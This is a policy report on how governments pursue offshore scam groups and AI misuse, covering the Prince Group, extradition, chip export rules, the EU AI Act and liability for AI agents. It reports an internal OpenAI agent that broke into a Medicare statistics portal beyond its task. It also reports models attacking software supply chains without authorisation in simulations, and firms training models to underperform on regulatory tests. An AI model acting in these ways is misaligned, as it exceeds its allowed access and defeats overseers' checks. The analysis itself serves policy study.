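Most of the nearly $17 billion that the FBI says it seized may come from one case that predates the order. Michael DeSombre, an assistant secretary of state, told Congress in June that the Justice Department had restrained more than $15 billion in cryptocurrency from scam centres since October 2025, according to Prokerala's *US expands crackdown on Asian scam gangs* (2026). If the FBI's total includes that money, the rest is about $2 billion. The November announcement did not include the amount that had reached victims.

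The losses are also uncertain. Prokerala's *US targets global scam hubs as losses soar* (2026) reported that in August DeSombre put Americans' reported losses to Southeast Asian scam groups at $12.5 billion in 2025, three times the 2023 level, and expected the true total to be much higher. By 21 September the State Department's figure was at least $18.2 billion, according to a statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 21, 2026* (2026). That would be 87% of the $20.9 billion that victims of all cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025. One region's groups are unlikely to account for that much of the total, so the State Department probably included losses that victims never reported.

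The FBI estimates that it prevented more than $690 million in losses, about 4% of the State Department's figure for one year. It also warned more than 11,000 Americans that scammers were targeting them. If the estimate comes from those warnings, it implies that those people would otherwise have lost an average of about $63,000 each. The loss figures end in 2025, before the order, so they cannot show whether the crackdown reduced fraud.

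### The Prince Group

The $15 billion case concerns the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that Britain and the United States sanctioned in October 2025. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* announced charges of fraud and money laundering conspiracy against the group's founder, Chen Zhi. Prosecutors also sued to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin that the United States already held. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Chen faced up to 40 years in prison but was still at large.

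Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *美國限制32名太子集團關聯人士入境* (2026). Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States. *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) reported that Chen's whereabouts and the status of the Chinese case were unknown, and that China had executed several leaders of scam compounds in the previous two years. Although the United States had the money, China had Chen, so an American jury may never hear the evidence against him.

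The US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies linked to the Prince Group in October 2025, another 35 in June 2026, and four people and 41 companies in November 2026. The Treasury said the third round was needed because the group's executives had evaded the first two by moving assets to shell companies, relatives and assistants. One official, Chen Bo, had transferred property in Japan and Cambodia to his wife and another person before the Treasury sanctioned him.

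Other governments made such evasion harder. Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan took action against Hu Xiaowei, whom the United States describes as the group's second-in-command, and Britain froze a London property worth about £53 million that his wife had bought in 2023. One country's sanctions reach only the assets within its power, but wealthy offenders tend to spread their money across several financial centres, some of which cooperate.

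The State Department also used visas. In July it announced a worldwide policy of restricting visas for people responsible for online scams and sextortion, and for their immediate families, according to *US Visa Restrictions Target Cyberscams and Sextortion* (2026). In September it restricted visas for 32 people, most of them linked to the Prince Group. A visa ban matters little to someone who never planned to visit the United States, though it may matter to an executive who wants to educate a child there. Visa bans can also make arrests harder by keeping suspects out of the country. Police caught two offshore gambling executives because they travelled through American airports.

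### How suspects and evidence cross borders

An extradition begins with a criminal charge. Prosecutors in country A send a request to country B, often after asking B's police to hold the suspect while the prosecutors prepare the papers. A court in B then checks that the alleged act is a serious crime in both countries and that no exception applies. A minister usually makes the final decision, and the suspect can appeal during the process.

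Conduct rules are easier to enforce across borders than many duties on AI firms because both countries must punish the act. Nearly every country punishes fraud, but few would punish a developer for releasing a model without a safety test. Cohen's partners were safe in Antigua because bookmaking was legal there, but they would have had a weaker case if they had stolen from their customers.

Some countries, including China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens. Where extradition is possible, a suspect who consents may travel within weeks, while one who contests extradition can delay it for years. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-storage site Megaupload, at the United States' request in January 2012, but the country's justice minister did not sign the extradition order until August 2024.

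Police usually obtain evidence from abroad through a separate process called mutual legal assistance. If police in A need records from a server in D, A's justice ministry sends a request to D's, which checks it against local law and asks a court to order the hosting company to hand over the records. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. In 2014 a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, found that requests normally took six months to two years.

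Those figures are old, but even a much faster system could be too slow for AI records. By default, OpenAI and Google keep their abuse-detection logs for at most three months, so police who waited ten months would find the logs deleted unless someone had told the company to keep them.

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened to signature in 2001, was designed partly to solve this problem. Its members run a 24-hour network of contacts that A can use to ask D to have data preserved. D must then keep the data for at least 60 days while A prepares the full request. These powers cover electronic evidence of any crime, so police could use them to investigate a telephone scam that involved no hacking. A member that refuses to extradite its own citizen for one of the convention's offences must refer the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks.

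American, Italian and French police used the convention in the CFAKE case, but China and Russia have not joined it. The United Nations adopted a wider cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 countries ratify it. Members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

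That scope worries human rights groups, because some governments punish criticism with sentences that long. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but nothing obliges it to refuse. A treaty also helps little when a government protects the suspects. Greig reports that the Prince Group had deep ties to the Cambodian government and operated freely until the United States, China and Thailand pressed Cambodia to raid the compounds.

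### What an arrest removes

Even a quick extradition comes after the harm. Convicting the fraudster does not return the teacher's savings unless investigators also find the money, and a fraudster who lives in a haven may never be convicted. Prison is an even poorer substitute for prevention when money cannot repair the damage, as when thousands of people have already seen an intimate image.

An arrest can still prevent later crimes if it removes someone the group cannot easily replace. The head of a scam compound has to recruit or traffic workers, keep officials friendly and launder the proceeds, and few people can do all of that. The Prince Group largely folded after Chen's arrest, according to Greig, and thousands of workers left the compounds. Spam recovered within four months of McColo's disconnection, whereas the Treasury was still pursuing the Prince Group's hidden money ten months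 after the arrest. But Chen's arrest came within months of sanctions and a very large seizure, so it is impossible to tell how much the arrest achieved by itself.

Lower-level managers can start again elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that Chui Kok Wa fled Cambodia after the raids and opened a new scam compound in Madagascar in the summer of 2026, which the authorities disrupted within months. Chui allegedly stole $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets, an average of about $7,000 each. The total is tiny compared with the Prince Group's. Chui seems to have lost most of the old operation's scale by moving to Madagascar, but the new one still reached people in Maryland and Oregon.

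AI may weaken the case for relying on arrests. DeSombre told the Senate that traffickers had brought hundreds of thousands of people into scam operations in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Operations that large need buildings, guards and food, so they are easy to find and expensive to move. Workers who escape can also describe them to the police. If AI agents took over the calls and messages, a much smaller group could run the same fraud from rented servers. Its leaders would need less skill managing people, so they would be easier to replace after an arrest. The group would still have to launder the money, which makes the launderers a better target than the agents' operators.

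## Duties on AI developers, cloud firms and chip sellers

A fraud group that replaces its callers with AI agents still has to rent computers or pay for access to a model. Several governments have therefore tried to put duties on the firms that sell these services. The most ambitious attempt, an American rule of November 2026, concerns rivalry with China rather than fraud, but it relies on the same kind of customer check.

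### Checking who rents computing power

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the United States require cloud firms to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The firms would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Like Curl and Rozenshtein later, Egan and Heim thought controls on cloud firms would be more precise than limits on chip sales, since a seller cannot recall a chip. They wanted the government to adjust the computing-power threshold as models improved, so that smaller developers would not face checks. They also wanted it to persuade other countries to adopt the same scheme.

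The Commerce Department published a broader draft rule in January 2024. American cloud firms and their foreign resellers would have had to identify every foreign customer, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment. They would also have had to report any who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered the seller in country B if it rented a server from an American firm. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order calling for the reports.

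That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but was never enforced. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud firm at risk of helping a customer break the rule was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model it was training.

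### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 it did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that those controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. It repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore use them in a data centre in Malaysia.

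Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left some firms unsure whether the licence requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed a year later that it did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia chips without licences in the meantime. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

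The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) officially attributes it to advances in cloud computing that had made it possible to get around the limits on shipping chips. The government was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

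### Who must check whom

Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

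"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. At $30 an hour per server, that costs about $25 million a year.

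Chip exporters have to check the data centres they supply, and data centres have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs its own licence, and one that was already doing so must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

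American export law treats deliberately avoiding facts as a form of knowledge, so an exporter gains little by not asking. The Justice Department's 2025 policy on cryptocurrency did nearly the opposite, giving platforms some reason not to look for their customers' crimes.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under its export rules. Few other governments could put such pressure on a haven.

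### Doubts about enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Other observers doubt that the government can make it work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the department gave no country-by-country evidence for singling out the five countries and did not explain how much new licences would help compared with better enforcement of existing ones.

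*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau has to enforce it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen this before. The government also skipped the usual public consultation, so firms had to start complying before they could point out problems. It is taking comments until January 2027.

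The Bureau relies heavily on checks that others carry out, and it can't easily verify them. Its January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China required, as one condition of sale, that buyers screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. If a Chinese buyer fails to do this, the United States can do little beyond stopping further shipments.

Firms could also avoid the threshold by dividing computing across sites. Data centres count together only if their operator links them to work as one. An operator could keep ten sites separate and let Chinese customers use 750 H200s at each without needing a licence. Separate sites would be of limited use for training a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips working closely together, but they would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer different requests.

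Morrison Foerster also says that some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may worry about penalties for past business.

### What carries over to fraud

The rule is meant to keep companies in rival countries from training advanced models that could support weapons programmes, espionage and cyberattacks. It would hardly affect the seller in country B, even if B were China, because the seller needs at most one eight-chip server, about 1% of the threshold. A rule that reached the seller would have to cover almost every business that rents a server to run AI, and most of those businesses are honest.

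Checking who ultimately owns a customer, not only where it is registered, would also help against groups such as Prince that hide behind shell companies. The United States can also influence a data centre in a country where it has no police, because the data centre will want more American chips later. This influence depends on the chips being hard to replace. A small host that rents out a few old chips needs new ones much less than a large data centre does.

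### Foreign providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service there, as well as those whose systems produce output that people in the EU use. According to the Act's preamble, this is meant to prevent circumvention. Foreign providers may also have to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

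If the retired teacher lives in the EU, the Act covers the bank-impersonation agent because its phone calls are output used there. The Act requires providers to design their systems so that people who talk to them know they are dealing with a machine. The seller would breach that duty on every call, but a regulator would have as much trouble collecting a fine as Italy has had with Clearview AI.

It is less clear whether a company owes duties for a model it never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, raises the question because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and a model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes such models. If it does, a developer could keep its riskiest work beyond the regulator's reach without moving it abroad, by not releasing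 it.

### Avoiding the Act without leaving

Large lawful developers can stay in the EU market but arrange their work so that fewer of the Act's duties apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The table lists the paper's main examples, except for moving part of the work abroad.

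| What the firm does | What it hopes to avoid |
|---|---|
| Has an employee approve each of the system's recommendations | The definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy |
| Passes the AI's results through ordinary rule-based software | The same definition, which leaves out traditional software |
| Describes commercial work as research | All duties, because scientific research is exempt |
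| Publishes a model that few others can afford to run | Some duties, because open-source models have lighter ones |
| Sells a school product as a general-purpose model | The heavy duties on high-risk systems in education |
| Trains a small model to imitate a large one | The extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Picks tests on which its model does badly, or trains it to do badly on them | The same extra duties, which can also depend on test results |
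| Adapts someone else's high-risk system with written prompts instead of further training | Becoming the legally responsible provider by modifying the system |

These tactics are predictions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* found little documented avoidance because the Act was new, and European courts may reject some of the tactics. Older cases suggest that firms do use such tactics. Chrysler designed a car in 2001 so that American environmental rules would class it as a light truck. The company imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on imported trucks, then removed the rear seats.

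Firms have a financial reason to prefer lawful avoidance to breaking the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for one system. The maximum fine for breaching most duties is at least €15 million, so ignoring a duty would save money on average only if the chance of the maximum fine were below about 2.7%. Lawful avoidance saves the same money and carries no fine if it succeeds. Technical standards could close some of the gaps that allow avoidance, as could requiring independent assessors, rather than the firms, to decide how risky a system is.

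### Britain's clause on foreign suppliers

In October 2026 the British government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them test their own models and sanction them if they refuse. The clause would reach foreign developers through their customers, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

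Smith objects that the government added the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. She also warns that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so a developer that withdrew would leave British firms without the tools they need to find weaknesses in their software. She cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

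These figures are weak evidence that the clause would cause more delays. Britain had no general AI law when developers held back those releases, so the 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or commercial choices. The AI Act could have caused only part of the four-point difference between Britain and the EU, because the two also differ in other ways.

The clause would probably work best on companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have British offices and customers. If an energy company uses an open-weight model that a Chinese firm has published, British inspectors could ask the developer for test results but could not make it repair copies that other people already hold. They could still order the energy company to stop using the model.

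### Rules for companies instead of models

Developers can sometimes avoid rules that depend on a model's size by training the model differently. Partly for this reason, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying the rules to the company as a whole. They would cover any company that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, whichever models it built.

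SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

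Training is also becoming harder to measure. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power a company uses to generate artificial training data. They would also have to decide whether the duties that apply to a large model should also apply to a small one whose architecture it improved. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

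Regulating the company also allows duties that are not tied to any one model, such as guarding research secrets and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know well. They accept that regulating companies would not replace laws against misuse. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines model and company criteria, placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year.

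A company's total spending is harder to disguise than the size of one training run. But an American statute based on company spending would still not cover a developer that spends its money in China and publishes the weights, unless it does business in the United States. A threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would also miss a developer in a haven if it saved most of the training cost by starting from an open model.

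### Duties on firms that modify models

Many businesses build on someone else's model by training it further or connecting it to other software. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether these firms should have duties of their own, because their changes can undo what the original developer did to comply with the law. One study it cites found a way, through OpenAI's service, to covertly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. Another found that even harmless training data can accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

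Modifications can also make a model more capable. Most of the techniques that Williams and colleagues review improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A rule that applies only to the original developer would not cover these gains.

There are strong practical arguments against regulating everyone who modifies a model. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, and many of them seem to be modified copies. Students, hospitals and small companies all modify models, and they may know little about how the original works. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from a modification, though such harm is difficult to trace.

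They conclude that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risk from later modifications, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. Duties on firms that modify models may also be justified, but only where a change probably creates an unacceptable risk and the duty would meaningfully reduce it. The EU's AI Office expects very few of these firms to fall under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

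The direct duty looks even weaker against offshore offenders. A seller who removes a model's refusals to commit fraud will not file a risk assessment, so honest firms would do nearly all the paperwork. Restrictions on the original developer work better, but only for hosted models. Applying them strictly to open models would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

### Who pays for these duties

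Customer checks require cloud firms to hold identity documents and ownership records that hackers could steal. Through these checks, the government also learns which companies and researchers are using AI and on what scale. No study has measured how much these checks harm cloud customers' privacy. Their benefit is also uncertain, because a check identifies the person who opened an account, but someone else may be using it with stolen credentials, as Storm-2139 did.

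Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of small developers' budgets. A €400,000 bill would consume a fifth of a €2 million project's budget but only 0.04% of a €1 billion one. Spending thresholds like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would exempt small firms, including those that cause harm.

Foreign rivals may also gain. A Malaysian data centre that depends on Chinese customers could replace its American chips with Chinese ones if those are good enough, and the United States would then lose its influence over it. The exemption for American companies in the five listed countries also gives them an advantage over local cloud firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the controls. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's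 commerce ministry had threatened to respond.

None of these duties takes an open-weight model away from people who already have it. The Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closest to controlling models directly. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the November rule repealed that requirement.

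The November rule may still affect open models indirectly. If the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open models lose access to chips they rent abroad, their next models may come out later or be less capable, which would also delay fraudsters who use them.

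## Which approach works against misuse of AI agents

Duties on developers, cloud firms and chip sellers mostly apply before anyone does harm. AI agents raise harder questions afterwards, because they can log in, make phone calls and spend money while their users do something else.

### What agents change

Agents make it cheap to attempt an attack repeatedly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

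A real intrusion would probably cost more, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded against a real company, each success would cost about $3,400, a small sum for someone planning extortion.

Cheap attempts also weaken the threat of punishment. The seller in country B faced an expected punishment of $5,000 a year, which is $50 per fraud over 100 frauds but only five cents per call over 100,000 calls by an agent. More calls should bring more complaints and make the seller easier to catch, but even a tenfold rise in the chance of punishment would bring the expected punishment to only 50 cents a call.

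One person can also use agents to attack victims in many countries at once. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes criminals who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. If each victim had been in a different country, 17 police forces would each have seen one attack and needed foreign help to link it to the others. The model's provider might have seen all 17 across a few accounts.

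The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the attacks in a later set of cases as cheaper but not new. Existing offences therefore still cover most of what criminals do with agents. They fit less well when an agent does something its user never asked for. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

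### Four cases

The table compares four kinds of agent from the point of view of the country where the victim lives.

| Case | Who can the country reach? | Who could have noticed? | How hard are the suppliers to replace? | Which lawful users would controls affect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud agent on a hosted model | The model provider, the victim's bank and phone company | The provider and the banks | A day for the model, weeks for a merchant account | People whose genuine payments a bank delays |
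| Intrusion agent on a self-hosted model abroad | The organisation under attack, and some exchanges | That organisation, and perhaps the host | Days for a server, and nobody can withdraw the model | Firms and researchers who run open models |
| Lawful user's agent that exceeds its instructions | The user and usually the developer | Whoever keeps the agent's logs | Not relevant, since the user isn't hiding | Anyone who uses agents for ordinary work |
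| Agent with no reachable operator | Perhaps its host, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | The host, if it looks | Days for a server, possibly longer for frozen money | Customers who rent servers anonymously |

### Fraud on a hosted model

If the bank-impersonation agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can refuse its requests and close the seller's account. Providers already do this without a legal duty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. These cases show that a provider can detect some misuse, but they don't measure how much it misses.

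Refusals alone are a weak control. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider therefore has to watch for repeated attempts and restrict the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Fraud is harder to refuse than hacking because many fraudulent requests look innocent.

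The provider is a poor gatekeeper by Kraakman's conditions because the seller can quickly switch to an open model, while the victim's bank is much harder to avoid. Bans will still stop careless offenders and slow down the others, and the provider's records may help police find them.

### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half the cost. If a fraudster tricks the retired teacher into sending £20,000 to an account in Britain, the teacher's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, though it may deduct up to £100. The limit is £85,000 per claim.

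The larger change was making the receiving bank pay a share of the refund. Under an earlier voluntary code, many banks refunded their own customers, but the bank that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing. That bank now loses money if it opens accounts for fraudsters or for the people who move the stolen money. A fraudster abroad still needs such an account to receive a domestic transfer, so the rule puts pressure on a service the fraudster can't easily do without.

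Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This figure excludes refunds because they only move losses from customers to banks.

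The rule applied to every bank at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and relied partly on differences between banks. The five banks that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%. The deterrence formula would predict this, because the first group had the most to lose. But banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, which would produce some of the same pattern.

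Some of the fraud probably moved to international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule does not cover. Reported losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Frontier Economics calculated that if the rule had caused all of this increase, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even after allowing for savings not yet in the data. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been rising since early 2023.

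Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule as more payments moved online and fraudsters adopted AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The evaluation also covers only one year, and victims of long investment scams may not yet have realised they lost money.

Refunds have become more common but still vary widely between banks. In the 18 months to March 2026, banks returned £316 million, 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered (PSR, 2026). Frontier Economics counted all confirmed scams, including those outside the rule, and found that the share refunded had risen from 54% to 65%. Rates at individual banks ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because banks record cases differently.

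The PSR reports no evidence that customers became careless or that small payment firms left the market, both of which critics had expected. However, only 24% of consumers in one survey knew about the rule, and it can't have made the others careless if they didn't know about it. Evidence of harm to honest customers is also limited, although some banks added delays and checks to payments.

For fraud agents, the British results favour duties on the victim's bank, supported by duties on phone carriers that admit foreign calls, account closures by model providers, and arrests where possible. The bank's duty is the same whether the caller is a person in Cambodia or software on a rented server. Such a duty is fairly likely to reduce the fraud it covers, but it is much less certain to reduce fraud overall. Extending it to foreign transfers would close one gap, but the sending bank would have to bear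 the whole loss because Britain can't bind the receiving bank. The sending bank might then refuse genuine payments abroad.

### Intrusion with a self-hosted model

In the second case, someone in a haven downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network. No model provider can refuse requests or close an account.

Running costs are unlikely to deter the operator. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 in computing charges with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices for using each developer's service, so running the models privately could cost more. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the simulated network, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. But if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model should be able to match GPT-6 Astra's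 result in the first half of 2027.

The host sees an ordinary customer renting chips, and may be in a country that won't help. If the host does close the account, the operator can rent another server within days, much as spammers did after the hosting company McColo was taken offline. The operator's money is easier to freeze, at an exchange or through a stablecoin issuer. Financial controls don't help if the operator wants to steal secrets or cause damage rather than earn money.

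This leaves most of the defence to the organisation under attack. Its government can require it to fix known weaknesses and report intrusions, as EU law already requires of many essential services. Hosted models can help these defenders in the months before open models become as capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A refund rule would do little here, because a payment can't undo the harm of a cancelled operation.

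Restricting open models would hurt lawful users more than any other option would. AISI notes that organisations can run these models without sending data to a provider, and can rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

Criminal law, duties on cryptocurrency exchanges and security duties on likely targets seem the best combination against an intruder who runs an AI agent privately. Confidence in this conclusion is low because the evidence comes from spam, cryptocurrency and a simulation without live defenders, and no study has measured how well any of these rules works against such an intruder.

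### The Medicare breach

The third case has already happened, although the lawful user was OpenAI itself. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026 when it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

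Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first learned of the breach from OpenAI. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency 29 days later, using an inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

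The difficulties here are deciding what OpenAI did wrong and detecting the breach, which Australia learned of only because the company looked for it. Offshoring was not a difficulty, because OpenAI is a large company that wants Australian customers, and it told the government what had happened.

### Intent and liability

Criminal law usually requires proof of what the accused knew or intended, and AI agents change little about this when the user intends the crime. When someone commits a crime through an unwitting person, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, courts have long treated the person who sent them as the offender. A subscriber who tells an agent to pose as a bank is in much the same position, and the typed instructions may be better evidence of intent than prosecutors normally get. The police still have to obtain those instructions before the provider deletes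 its logs, or seize the server if the model ran privately.

Users are harder to prosecute when the instructions they give an agent are vague. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, discusses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. She notes that such an agent might design and market products, and might or might not follow the rules on them. If it sold fake medicine, its user could truthfully deny having asked for that. Prosecutors would have to show that the user knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and for some offences even that would not be enough.

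The Medicare breach is an even harder case because computer-crime laws commonly require that a person meant to get into a system and knew they had no permission. Whoever asked the agent to research medical spending probably had neither that intent nor that knowledge. Civil liability, which makes the responsible party pay for the damage, fits this case better, and a legislature can base it on negligence or make it strict.

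Under negligence, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million breach, and isolating it from outside systems would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce the expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000, which is more than it costs, so a court should find a deployer who skipped it negligent. A deployer who took the precaution would owe nothing if a breach happened anyway.

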